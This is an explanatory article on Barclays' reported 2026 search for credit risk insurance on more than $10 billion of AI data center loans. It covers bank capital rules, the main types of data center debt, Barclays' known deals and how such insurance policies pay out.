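# Barclays' search for default protection on more than $10 billion of AI data center debt

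## What Barclays was reported to be seeking

The British bank Barclays makes loans to finance data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In late October 2026 Bloomberg reported that the bank was looking for default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt so it could lend more. Default protection is any contract that pays a lender when a borrower defaults. Barclays was asking about one kind, credit risk insurance, in which an insurer pays the lender an agreed share of its loss when a named borrower fails to pay.

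### The report and its sources

Duarte and Shaw (2026) reported in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* that the bank had spent recent weeks assessing insurers' appetite for the risk. Their Bloomberg story, which Insurance Journal carried on 29 October, cited people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. They described the talks as exploratory and said the size and timing of any deals had not been finalized. A Barclays representative declined to comment.

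Claims Journal ran the story a day later as *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). In that version, one of the sources said Barclays wanted insurers to take on more than half of the credit risk for some of the facilities. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower will not pay what it owes. A facility is a loan agreement that lets a borrower draw up to a set amount, as with an overdraft.

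Some of these details are better sourced than others. Duarte and Shaw attribute the soundings among insurers to "people", so that report rests on more than one source. The story opens with the figure of more than $10 billion and gives no source for it, though it presumably comes from the same people. That figure is a minimum, and it measures the debt rather than the amount of insurance. For example, if insurers took exactly half of every loan in a $10 billion pool, they would cover $5 billion, though nobody has reported such terms. The 50% figure is the weakest. It comes from one person and applies only to some facilities, and "more than 50%" could mean 51% or 90%.

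The opening sentence also gives the aim of making room for more lending without attribution. This is plausible, because banks commonly use credit risk insurance for this purpose, but Barclays did not confirm it. A representative of HSBC, which was making similar inquiries, did describe that bank's plans as normal portfolio management.

Copies of the story on several websites add no evidence, because they all reproduce the same Bloomberg text. A second Bloomberg story, *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026), adds only a little. It reported on 30 October that Barclays "is looking for insurance" on the debt, and mentioned Deutsche Bank in the same passage on lenders making similar moves. Duarte worked on both stories, so the second is better read as the same newsroom repeating its account than as separate confirmation.

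### What nobody disclosed

The story leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the plan:

- The borrowers. Duarte and Shaw mention the soaring funding needs of the largest cloud companies, but as the reason for the demand. They do not say which companies owe Barclays the money.
- The insurers that Barclays approached, and how many of them there were.
- The price. An insurer charges a premium, and without knowing it nobody outside the talks can tell whether the cover would be worth buying.
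- How long the cover would last, and whether it would run for the full life of each loan.
- The share that insurers would take on the remaining facilities, the ones to which the 50% figure does not apply.
- Whether the $10 billion counts only money that borrowers have already drawn, or also money that Barclays has promised and not yet paid out.
- Any target for new lending. The story has no figure for the capital that Barclays hoped to free or for the loans it hoped to make with it.

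Bloomberg's sources described Barclays asking how much insurers might be willing to take on. They described no insurer, particular loan, price or signed policy, so "purchase" is the wrong word for what Bloomberg reported. The headline, about turning to insurers to hedge billions, is easy to misread as news of a completed deal.

Inquiries like this can change or end without a deal. HSBC first tested insurers' interest in a portfolio of only data center loans, then moved on to talks about a series of project finance deals, only some of which involved AI. The outcome for Barclays also depended on insurers, some of which had signaled that they were near their limit for data center risk.

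News searches on 6 December 2026 found no report of a deal. This is weak evidence that none exists, because credit insurance policies are private contracts and a bank could sign several without press coverage. As of that date, it is accurate to say only that Barclays sought the protection or was looking to buy it.

### Why a loan takes up capital

A bank might pay for such a policy because most of the money it lends belongs to other people, chiefly depositors and investors who hold the bank's bonds. A smaller part belongs to the bank's shareholders, and this part is the cushion that absorbs losses first. For example, a bank might lend $100, using $90 from depositors and bondholders and $10 from shareholders. If the borrower repays only $95, the shareholders lose $5 and everyone else gets their money back. If the borrower repays only $80, the shareholders lose all $10 and the depositors and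 bondholders are short by another $10.

Regulators want to make the second outcome rare, so they require banks to fund part of their lending with regulatory capital, which is money that can absorb losses. The rule limits how much a bank may lend for each dollar its shareholders have at stake. The usual phrase "hold capital against a loan" misleads many people because it suggests cash in a vault, when the bank has in fact lent the money out.

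The rules require less capital for loans they classify as safer, so a loan to a stable government needs less than a loan to a half-built data center. They do this using risk-weighted assets (RWA), the total of the bank's exposures after each is multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. For example, a $100 loan adds $50 to the total if its weight is 50% and $100 if its weight is 100%.

The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is a bank's highest-quality loss-absorbing capital, mostly shareholders' equity, divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators set a minimum, banks aim to stay some way above it, and investors watch the ratio closely as a measure of a bank's health.

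According to Zacks' *Barclays Q3 Earnings Dip Y/Y as Costs, Credit Impairment Charges Rise*, Barclays had total assets of £1,629.2 billion at the end of September 2025, risk-weighted assets of £357.4 billion ($480.4 billion) and a CET1 ratio of 14.1%, which implies about £50 billion of CET1 capital. A $10 billion pool of the loans in the Bloomberg story would equal about 2% of the group's risk-weighted assets if every dollar lent counted as a full dollar of risk-weighted assets. That 100% weight is an assumption for illustration, as nobody has published the weights that Barclays applies to these loans.

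Each new loan adds to risk-weighted assets, so the ratio falls if the cushion stays the same size. A bank that wants to keep lending without lowering the ratio can enlarge the cushion, by keeping more of its profit or selling new shares, or it can shrink its existing risk-weighted assets. Barclays did the latter when it completed the sale of its German consumer finance arm in February 2025, which released around €4 billion of risk-weighted assets and raised its CET1 ratio, according to City AM's *Barclays shares rise after new buyback launch and jump in income*. Credit risk insurance that meets the regulator's conditions also reduces risk-weighted assets, and the bank keeps the loan.

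Barclays does not seem to have been short of capital when it approached insurers. *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026) summarizes the results that the bank published on 22 October 2026, a week before the Bloomberg story. Barclays kept its full-year guidance of a CET1 ratio between 13% and 14%, while the market expected 14.2%. The 12.4% ratio in that day's announcement of Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) is for Barclays Bank PLC, a subsidiary, not the whole group.

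So the plan looks more like an attempt to support more lending with existing equity than to fix a capital shortfall. Barclays had reasons to use equity sparingly even at a comfortable capital ratio. City AM lists among the bank's targets returning more than £10 billion to shareholders by 2026 and earning more than 12% a year on tangible equity, which is roughly shareholders' money minus items such as goodwill. Barclays can't return equity to shareholders while that equity is backing a loan, and the more equity a loan needs, the more it has to earn to meet the 12% target. These targets probably drove the talks with insurers, though this is a guess.

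### The borrowing behind the plan

Demand for these loans starts with the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. They rent out computing power and storage from their data centers and also use them for their own products. For years they could pay for new data centers mostly out of profits. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, the hyperscalers' investment has grown far beyond its usual level and they are borrowing to fund a rising share of it. They issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of which run for more than five years.

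Single projects have grown too. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $30 billion deal to fund Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. A package of that size would have been unprecedented five years earlier, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, but it was soon one of many. Duarte and Shaw cite the consultancy McKinsey's projection that worldwide spending on data centers will reach $6.7 trillion by 2030. That forecast may be too high, but even a much smaller total would mean a great deal of borrowing.

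Lenders and investors were already showing signs of strain by the time of the Barclays talks. A market measure of Meta's credit risk had reached a record high the week before, after the company's plans to raise spending revived fears of more debt. Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed" because it had not found a good way to offload the risks of the borrowing.

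Two months earlier, Andrew Ashman, who runs Barclays' loan syndication team for Asia-Pacific, had described a similar squeeze in Asia. In an interview that appears in Arabic in الاقتصادية's *باركليز* (2026), he said banks in the region were reporting very high exposure to data centers, and he expected them to favor borrowers they already knew or deals that paid more. The article also includes Bloomberg data that put the region's data center loans at a record $15 billion for the year to date, 27% more than in the same period of 2025. Ashman's remarks show that Barclays' loan bankers were thinking about how much of this debt banks could carry, but not that Barclays had reached a limit of its own, because he was talking about other lenders in one region.

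### Why a bank insures loans it chose to make

It may seem odd for a bank to approve a loan and then pay someone else to share the risk, because the payment reduces its income from a sound loan, and it would seem to have no reason to make an unsound one.

Capital is part of the reason a bank might buy protection on a loan it considers good. The loan ties up equity that the bank would like to use again, and the bank pays the premium to free up some of it. Duarte and Shaw say lenders generally make such deals because sharing the risk of losses frees up regulatory capital and lets them bid for more business.

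The other part is concentration. A hundred sound loans to unrelated businesses are safer than a hundred sound loans to companies that all depend on demand for AI, because disappointing demand could hurt all of those companies at once. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* quotes Matthew Moniot of the fund manager Man Group, who told the Financial Times that the sums for data centers are so large that banks quickly start "choking". Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital pointed to the small number of operators and to construction projects that can fail or run far over budget. Investment firms get better terms for taking on a bank's risk when the bank is nervous, so their warnings should be discounted somewhat, though the point about the small number of operators is hard to dispute.

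A less charitable reading is that banks have begun to doubt the boom they are financing. In December 2025, almost a year before the Barclays talks, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge* (2025) described banks preparing to lend massive amounts to AI companies while looking for protection from a bubble that their own loans might be inflating. The request to insurers does not show which motive weighed more with Barclays, because a bank would ask for cover whether it was getting worried or trusted its borrowers and wanted to lend them more. Knowing who the borrowers are would help more, since a loan that a hyperscaler has promised to repay carries a very different risk from a loan to a young company with one large customer.

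## Which loans could be covered

Nobody has said publicly which loans Barclays wants to insure. They are "AI-linked facilities" in the Claims Journal version of the Bloomberg story, and Duarte and Baigorri call them "AI-infrastructure credit". Either phrase could describe a loan to build a data center, a loan to buy its chips, or a credit line for a company that rents out computing power.

HSBC's talks with insurers concerned project finance deals, which are loans to a company set up for one project, repaid from that project's income. Developers commonly pay for large data centers this way, so such loans may well make up much of Barclays' pool too. HSBC's talks are the closest thing to a clue, but they are thin evidence about Barclays' plans.

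### Types of AI data center debt

The table gives the usual terms of the four main types. Individual deals depart from them, and some combine two types.

| Type of debt | Who borrows | What repays the lender | What the lender can seize | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction or project finance loan | A company that owns one data center or campus | Rent from the tenant, then a new loan or bond | The land, the buildings and the rights under the lease | Three to five years |
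| Loan secured on chips | A neocloud, usually through a subsidiary | Customers' payments for computing power | The chips and the customer contracts | About five years |
| Short-term loan awaiting a bond sale | A developer or its project company | The money from the bonds | Usually the project's assets, sometimes with another company's guarantee | From a few months to about two years |
| Credit line | A hyperscaler, a neocloud or an AI developer | The company's general income, or new borrowing | Often nothing if the company is strong | Up to about five years |

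Most data centers start with a construction loan. An ordinary property lender looks mainly at the building's value. Messina, Moniri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyperscaler Data Centers* that lenders to these projects also examine the tenant's credit, the lease, the developer's record and the construction contracts. If the project fails, these lenders generally have no claim on the developer's other assets.

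These loans vary widely in size. S&P Global (2026) found a $25 million mortgage on a data center in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, at the lower end of its loan data. Bloomberg's *CREDIT DAYBOOK AMERICAS* (2025) reported that banks were preparing $38 billion of debt in October 2025 for data centers tied to the software company Oracle. They had split it into two secured facilities of $23.25 billion and $14.75 billion.

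A developer can also borrow through the project's parent company. This lender has a claim on the parent's shares in the project, not on the building, and is repaid from whatever cash the project passes up to the parent. It ranks behind the construction lenders, so it takes losses before they do. "Data center debt" could mean either kind of loan, even though their risks can be very different.

Chip loans mostly go to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power for AI and often borrow heavily. Lenders usually care more about a neocloud's customer than about the hardware. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan, which Moody's rated A3, well within investment grade (the range for safer borrowers). According to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, it was the first investment-grade loan secured on AI computing equipment and a customer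 contract.

Later loans were backed by weaker customers or shorter contracts. One paid for equipment to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings, and CoreWeave agreed to pay 4.5 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate. The margin on a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026 was 5.5 points, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). That loan runs for about five years, until September 2031, but CoreWeave said the customer contracts behind it last about three years on average. Repayment of any debt still outstanding when those contracts end will depend on CoreWeave renewing them or finding new customers for chips that will by then be several years old.

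The borrower does not have to be a neocloud. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy the chipmaker's chips and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the value of the used equipment, up to the amount of the debt that ranks first for repayment. This moves part of the risk that the chips become outdated from the lenders to Broadcom. Barclays is not among the banks Broadcom named.

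A developer may need a bridge loan, which is repaid from a later bond sale, if investors aren't ready to buy its bonds because the building is unfinished or the company has no credit rating. Nexus Data Centers is in roughly this position with a campus it is building in Hubbard, Texas, where Anthropic will be the main tenant. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, puts the whole package at $16 billion and reports that Google is backing the senior debt, which has first claim on repayment. Nexus may sell high-yield bonds to repay $15 billion of bank loans, but it needs a credit rating first, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026). If the bonds don't sell, the banks can still seek repayment from Google. Banks that make a bridge loan without such a guarantee rely mostly on a bond sale to be repaid.

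A credit line differs from the other three because it funds a company rather than a particular asset. The company can draw money, repay it and draw it again, or never draw any. The bank must usually hold some capital even against the undrawn part. It is debatable whether such a line counts as "AI infrastructure" debt, because the borrower could spend the money on chips or on salaries.

### The life of a project loan

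DataBank, an American data center company, is building a campus in Red Oak, Texas, and its financing follows the usual sequence. The financing is a useful example because several trade publications have reported on it in some detail, but nothing connects the original loan to Barclays' talks with insurers.

Lenders want a lease signed before they lend because rent will be the project's only source of income. DataBank, for example, had already leased out the first three buildings when it announced a $2 billion construction loan in April 2026, as World Construction Network reported. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's survey *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes hyperscalers often signing leases that require them to pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. When the tenant is Microsoft or Google, the rent from such a lease is highly dependable.

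The lease can also weaken the project if it lets the tenant leave when the building is late, because a construction delay then threatens the project's income. Many projects have only one large tenant, so there may be no other rent. A neocloud tenant with a weak credit rating adds to the risk, and lenders then look for a guarantee from its parent or from a hyperscaler, or ask what the building would earn from another tenant.

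Next, a group of banks commits the money. The banks typically want to see the lease, a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price, an appraisal, an engineering report and an environmental assessment first. The Japanese bank MUFG arranged the Red Oak loan, and other banks and institutional lenders also lent. The three buildings will have 180 megawatts of power in total, so the loan comes to about $11 million per megawatt. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of an AI data center at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt without computers and $21 million to $31 million with them. The Red Oak loan presumably pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling, and the customer will bring its own chips.

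Because this is a construction loan, DataBank draws the $2 billion in stages as the work proceeds. Work on the first Red Oak building began in 2024 and should finish in 2027, and the other two buildings should follow in 2028, according to Bisnow's *DataBank Secures $2B Construction Loan For Red Oak Data Centers*. An unfinished building earns no rent, so interest during construction has to come from the loan or the developer's own money.

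Construction is a risky period for a lender because the debt grows every month, while a half-built data center is worth little to anyone except the people finishing it. A guaranteed maximum price puts cost overruns on the contractor, if the contractor can afford them. The risk of delay is harder to pass on. Cleary Gottlieb points out that even experienced contractors can run into outside delays that give the tenant a right to end the lease and may also keep a hyperscaler's guarantee from ever taking effect.

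Permits are one source of delay. In July 2026, New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscaler data centers for up to a year. The pause would have little effect on a developer that already had all its permits, but one still waiting for them could be left with land it can't yet build on.

Electricity is the largest single constraint on development, according to Cleary Gottlieb. It reports that projects completed in 2022 had taken five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, compared with less than three years for those completed in 2008. A building can be finished on schedule and still earn nothing because it has no power. Red Oak looks better placed than most projects to get power. DataBank's president, Kevin Ooley, said the loan and existing power commitments would speed up delivery by about 18 months, according to Construction Owners. Nexus is building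 a gas-fired power plant on its Texas site, which reduces its dependence on the grid but adds a second construction project.

Once a data center opens and the tenant starts paying rent, the construction risk is gone and the lender's main worry is that the tenant will stop paying. A hyperscaler is unlikely to do so, but a young AI company might if it lost a big customer or couldn't raise more money. The project would then need a new tenant for a building designed for the previous one, possibly while other AI companies were also cutting back.

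The effect of outdated chips on a loan depends on what secures it. Estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three to seven years, according to Cleary Gottlieb. If the loan is secured on chips, the collateral loses value as they become outdated. A landlord like DataBank is better protected because the building will outlast several generations of hardware. But newer chips can need more power and cooling than an old building provides, and a tenant may prefer to move to a newer site when its lease ends. This risk falls mostly on whoever owns the building after the first loan is repaid, but a new lender will consider it before agreeing to refinance.

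Most projects have to refinance. Suppose a project owes $2 billion at 7% interest and has $200 million a year left from its rent after expenses. It can pay the first year's interest of $140 million, but it would need about 18 years to pay off the debt, and a construction loan runs for only three to five years. When the loan falls due, the borrower has to borrow most of the money from someone else. If nobody will lend it, the borrower defaults, even if the tenant has paid all its rent.

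The replacement may be a longer loan from a wider group of lenders, a private sale of notes, or bonds backed by the rent. DataBank has sold such bonds before; Bisnow lists a $1.1 billion sale backed by hyperscale data centers among the company's financings of the previous year. Refinancing normally gets cheaper once a building is open, because the new lender takes no construction risk. Messina and colleagues advise developers to start planning for it as early as possible.

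In late 2026 some borrowers could still refinance on good terms, but riskier ones were struggling. In CommercialSearch's *Affinius, Corscale JV Lands $975M Refi for NoVa Data Center*, an executive at the property adviser Newmark described strong interest in good buildings with investment-grade tenants, though he was discussing a deal his own firm had worked on. By contrast, the yield on a five-year CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July 2026 to 15% in October, according to an Economist article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). In *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) took the high interest rate on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway as a sign that lenders were nervous.

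A bank that made a sound construction loan in 2024 could find in 2028 that bond investors are no longer interested, even though the building is open and the tenant is paying. A strong tenant makes this much less likely but doesn't eliminate the risk, because the loan may fall due when investors aren't buying.

### Data center financings that involved Barclays

Public sources link Barclays to several AI and data center deals. These deals show the kind of business it does, but there is no evidence that any of them is among the loans it wants to insure.

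A deal's headline size is a poor guide to how much any one bank has at risk. In November 2025 about 20 banks were providing roughly $18 billion for an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Four of them ran the deal, brought in the others and planned to sell the debt on. Banks in such a group seldom commit equal amounts, but if these had, each would have started with about $900 million, and held less after the sale. An arranger may keep a large part of the debt, a small part or none, and if the borrower defaults later, it can lose money only on the part it kept.

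Barclays had a role at Red Oak, though not necessarily as a lender. In June 2026 DataBank added $650 million to the original $2 billion to pay for a fourth building. Banks provided $400 million, and investors bought $250 million of notes in a private sale. Barclays and TD Securities were joint placement agents for the notes, with MUFG in the lead, according to AI Infra Summit (2026). A placement agent finds buyers for a fee and doesn't have to hold any of the notes, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Barclays did. DataBank referred to the customer for the original buildings only as "our customer".

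Barclays' property lending arm also appears in a $1.3 billion refinancing of a finished data center in New Albany, Ohio. The borrower was a joint venture between affiliates of the investment firm Blackstone and the data center company QTS. CommercialSearch reported the deal shortly before it was due to close and listed Barclays Capital Real Estate among at least eight banks. The refinancing used commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from property loans. Banks in such deals usually make the mortgage and then sell it to bond investors, so Barclays probably did not expect to keep much of it for long.

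Barclays' other known deals are credit lines for Anthropic, which have no tenant because they fund the company rather than a building. Barclays was one of seven banks in a five-year, $2.5 billion line that Anthropic arranged in May 2025, according to SFNet (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic was close to agreeing a $15 billion line, and Barclays was expected to take a significant position, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is close to finalizing a $15B pre-IPO credit facility* (2026). That newsletter was summarizing a Bloomberg story, and the terms could still change, so this is weaker evidence than a lender list from a finished deal.

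A bank may join a credit line like this for reasons that have little to do with the interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook Business notes that banks that make larger loan commitments before a big share sale often get better roles in it. Fees from the sale could make up for low interest on the loan. The bank would still have a large commitment to one AI company, and it might later want to share that risk with an insurer.

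These deals cannot account for most of the debt in the Bloomberg story. Even if Barclays had kept all $250 million of the Red Oak notes, an eighth of the Ohio refinancing, a seventh of the first Anthropic line and a sixth of the second, its share would have been about $3.3 billion. That is less than a third of the more than $10 billion it reportedly sought to cover, and its real share was probably far lower.

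The rest must be in other deals. Press reports on a loan from 20 banks tend to name only the few that led it, so Barclays could hold part of the New Mexico loan, or of some other large financing, without being named.

### Data center lending in Asia-Pacific

Barclays' bankers have talked about the strain on lenders most openly in Asia. When Andrew Ashman described banks' high exposure there at the start of September 2026, data center loans in the region had reached about $29 billion since the beginning of 2025, according to Bloomberg data in الاقتصادية. A record $15 billion of that came in 2026, already more than the total for all of 2025.

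DayOne Data Centers, a Singaporean company, was in talks to double an existing loan to as much as $7 billion. This would be the largest debt financing for a data center in Asia and equal almost half of the region's lending for the year so far. Some banks were already trying to reduce their holdings. For example, the corporate lending arm of the French bank Crédit Agricole had sought to get out of part of a loan to a Hong Kong data center, according to Bloomberg's sources.

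The regional totals suggest that most of the debt in Barclays' pool is more likely to be in the United States or Europe, where the largest projects are also easier to find. If the whole pool were in Asia-Pacific, Barclays would hold more than a third of all bank lending to data centers there since the start of 2025, which is hard to believe of a British bank in a market with many local lenders.

Richard Satchwell, who runs capital markets financing for Barclays in the region, said the bank loan market could not supply all the money data centers were likely to need, and that Barclays was looking at ways to move clients toward long-term bonds. This shift was further along in the United States, where data center owners and fiber-optic network companies sold about $23 billion of asset-backed bonds in 2025, up 86%. Satchwell sells bond financing, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he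 is right, repayment of many Asian construction loans will depend on a bond market that is still developing.

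## How a credit insurance policy on a bank loan works

Whichever loans Barclays wants to cover, it would most likely use non-trade credit insurance, which covers credit risk on ordinary loans and project debt rather than on unpaid invoices for goods. Banks already use it for project loans on a large scale. In the *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026) by IACPM, an association of bank credit portfolio managers, the responding banks reported cover on $28.2 billion of project finance at the end of 2024, out of about $191 billion of cover in total.

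No policy from the Barclays talks is public, if one exists. The best guide to the likely terms is a model form that lenders and insurers in London can use as a starting point. People from banks, insurers, brokers and law firms drafted it to cover one borrower's debt under one loan agreement, according to the Loan Market Association's *LMA publishes a model form CRI policy document* (2022). They also intended banks to be able to use such policies to reduce their capital requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *LMA publishes first of its kind model form of credit risk insurance* (2022).

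Four months later, the Lloyd's Market Association's *IUA/LMA User Guide to LMA Credit Risk Insurance Policy* (2022) added notes on market practice from two insurers' associations. The notes are advice to insurers, so they often warn against concessions that a bank would like. The policy form is not binding, and the parties have to fill in the price, the percentages and most time limits.

### Arranging the cover

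The bank normally asks a broker to find insurers. The broker describes the loan to several and asks how much each would cover and at what price. Going by Bloomberg's account, Barclays was at or just before this stage in October 2026, though nobody has reported whether it used a broker.

Insurers know the borrower mostly through the bank, so the bank has a legal duty to disclose material facts to them. Under the model form, it must disclose every material fact that its deal team knows or should have found through the checks it usually makes on similar uninsured loans. The bank therefore can't check an insured loan less carefully just because insurers will share the loss. For a data center loan, insurers would presumably want much the same documents as the lenders, above all the lease and the construction contract.

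Some of those papers may be confidential. DataBank, for example, has not publicly named its customer at Red Oak. The bank doesn't have to break a confidentiality agreement, but it must try to get permission to share the information and, where the law allows, must tell the insurers that it is withholding something. An insurer might then have to decide on a loan without seeing, for example, a clause that lets the tenant leave if the building is delivered late.

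A mistake at this stage can leave the bank without cover. The form relies on the UK's Insurance Act 2015, under which an insurer can refuse every claim if the bank misled it deliberately or recklessly. If the bank made an honest mistake, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the facts. For instance, an insurer that would have charged twice the premium can pay only half the claim.

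Several insurers usually share a large loan. In a hypothetical case, ten insurers might each take $30 million of a $300 million total. Each normally owes only its own part, so if one fails, the others don't make up the difference. Insurers also don't usually set money aside for the bank in advance. Duarte and Baigorri contrast this with significant risk transfers, in which investors typically deposit assets upfront to cover the first losses on a pool of loans. A bank with an insurance policy has only the insurers' promise to pay, which is why the form has a place for a minimum credit rating, with A- from Standard & Poor's as the sample wording.

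Once the insurers have signed, the bank pays premiums on an agreed schedule. Insurers normally also want a minimum premium, which they keep if the policy ends early. This could matter for construction loans, because a developer may refinance soon after a building opens. Whether the cover is worth buying depends on the premium and on how much capital it frees.

### While the borrower keeps paying

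The bank remains the lender. It collects the interest, monitors construction and deals with the borrower, much as it would without insurance.

The bank's main new constraint is that it can't freely change the loan. Under the model form, it needs the insurers' written consent before it agrees to any material amendment, because they priced the loan as it stood when they signed. Lenders to data centers get many requests for amendments, such as when a contractor falls behind and the developer wants a later completion date, or when the developer decides to add a fourth building to a campus, as DataBank did.

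If a bank agrees to a change without asking its insurers, then under the form's wording an insurer can use the breach to reduce or refuse a claim, even if the change could not have made the actual loss more likely. A bank might waive a minor reporting requirement, lose money two years later because the tenant failed, and then have to argue with its insurers about the waiver. The waiver would count only if it were material, but the two sides may disagree about what is material.

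A majority of the banks behind a large loan can often change its terms. Under the form, an insured bank that is outvoted keeps its cover. A bank that wants to vote for a change must first ask its insurers for consent, and with ten insurers it may need ten answers. Loan agreements sometimes take away a lender's vote if it doesn't respond by a deadline, so the form includes an optional clause under which an insurer's silence counts as consent.

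The borrower may not know that its loan is insured. Trade credit policies often forbid the policyholder from telling the debtor about the insurance, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Claim Game* (2025). Insurers have reason to want the same secrecy for loans, since a borrower that knows its bank is insured might bargain harder in a crisis. The model form also has a confidentiality clause, though the parties can change it. So the companies whose loans Barclays hopes to insure may not know that the bank is seeking cover.

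A policy that forbids disclosure can make rescue talks awkward. Clifford Chance advises that a bank with such a policy should not tell the debtor the real reason if it has to pause talks while insurers decide.

### From a missed payment to a payout

If the borrower misses a payment, the bank has to notify the insurers promptly, usually within 30 days, and it should already have warned them if it expected problems. Late notice doesn't invalidate a claim under the model form. Trade credit policies can be stricter, and Clifford Chance warns that insurers may be entitled to reduce the cover.

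Then a waiting period begins and lasts for the number of days set in the policy. Some borrowers pay late because of a dispute or a delayed transfer, and the waiting period keeps insurers from covering a missed payment that the borrower may still make. While it waits, the bank must take reasonable steps to limit the loss.

To claim, the bank sends the insurers a proof of loss, a formal statement of what the borrower has failed to pay. The insurers may ask for more documents or hire a loss adjuster to check the amount. The notes give 180 days as the market norm for deciding a claim. Banks and insurers often prefer to try restructuring the debt before any claim, so the notes advise against making the claim deadline too tight. One optional clause releases the insurers if the bank has not sent a proof of loss within twelve months.

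After a default, lenders can usually demand the whole loan at once, which is called acceleration, but insurers don't normally have to pay out all at once. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, a policy normally covers each payment as it falls due, and the date of acceleration counts as the date of default only if the insurers agree. Otherwise, they pay their share of each missed payment on the dates in the original loan agreement.

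For a construction loan this can mean a long wait, because most of the principal is due at the end. If the borrower stops paying in the second year of a five-year loan, the insurers might cover three years of missed interest before paying much of the principal. The bank still gets its money if the insurers stay solvent, but it has to fund the loan in the meantime. Paying at once also benefits the insurers, who stop covering interest, but the bank normally has to pay the remaining premiums immediately.

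An insurance payout does not reduce the amount that the bank can claim from the borrower, according to a legal opinion on English law commissioned by ITFA (2024), a trade finance industry body. The lenders can still sell the data center or find a new tenant for it, and the bank shares its part of the proceeds with the insurers. Once insurers have paid, they also usually gain the right to pursue the borrower in the bank's place, so the bank must not give up claims that they could have used.

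Selling a half-built data center can be expensive. Policies usually specify how to divide recoveries, and some let the bank deduct its legal and other costs from the proceeds first. Clifford Chance recommends discussing these costs with insurers before incurring them.

### What the insurers leave out

The insurers generally pay whatever the reason for the missed payment, whether construction ran late, the tenant went bankrupt or the project couldn't refinance. This is a large part of the policy's appeal to data center lenders, because many things can go wrong with these projects.

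Most exclusions concern the bank itself. Insurers don't cover losses caused by the bank's fraud or other illegal acts, its serious breaches of the loan agreement, or its insolvency. The bank also has to promise that the borrower's obligations are legally valid, so it bears any losses caused by a badly drafted loan agreement. Many policies also exclude losses caused by nuclear accidents and chemical or biological weapons.

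A bank insuring a data center loan should check whether the policy covers defaults caused by cyberattacks. The form includes an optional clause confirming that the insurers will pay even if a cyberattack or computer failure causes the default. Lloyd's, the London insurance marketplace, requires a policy to either confirm or exclude this cover, so the bank would know whether it was covered.

The policy may also exclude some of what the borrower owes. Insurers usually don't cover default interest, late fees or the lender's expenses, and the parties can choose to cover only principal. Interest on a $500 million loan at 7% is $35 million a year. If the policy covered only principal, the bank would have no insurance for unpaid interest, however high the insured percentage.

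### An example with a $500 million loan

The insured percentage is the share of each loss that the insurers pay, and the bank bears the rest. The figures in this example are invented and are not Barclays' terms. A bank lends $500 million for five years and insures 60% of it. The borrower defaults when it still owes the full amount, and the bank never recovers $200 million. Ignoring interest, premiums and legal costs, the insurers pay $120 million and the bank loses $80 million.

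The insurers pay 60% of the $500 million, or $300 million. The bank later sells the data center for $300 million and splits the money in the same proportion, giving the insurers $180 million and keeping $120 million. The insurers have lost $120 million. The bank has received $420 million in total, so it has lost $80 million.

Before the sale, the insurers have paid out $300 million, even though their final loss is much smaller. They need to have that money available and could then wait years for the sale.

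If the bank spent $10 million on legal costs for the sale and deducted that from the proceeds, the total loss would rise to $210 million. The insurers would bear $126 million of it and the bank $84 million.

The length of the cover can matter far more. The table shows the same $200 million loss under a policy that lasts only three years.

| Policy and default | Insurers lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
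| Cover lasts as long as the loan | $120 million | $80 million |
| Cover ends after year three; borrower can't make the final repayment in year five | Nothing | $200 million |
| Cover ends after year three; borrower defaults in year two and insurers agree to treat the whole loan as due | $120 million | $80 million |
| Cover ends after year three; borrower defaults in year two and insurers keep to the original schedule | $12 million | $188 million |

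In the last row's example, only $50 million of principal was due between the default and the end of the cover. The insurers pay 60% of that, or $30 million. They get back $18 million because the sale brings in 60 cents for each dollar of debt. The other $450 million was due after the policy ended, so the insurers owe nothing on it.

The notes to the model form recommend that a policy run until the borrower's final payment is due, which avoids this problem. A bank might still accept shorter cover because it is cheaper or because insurers won't commit for longer. Shorter cover would be poor value for many data center loans, which depend on refinancing and so are riskiest at the end.

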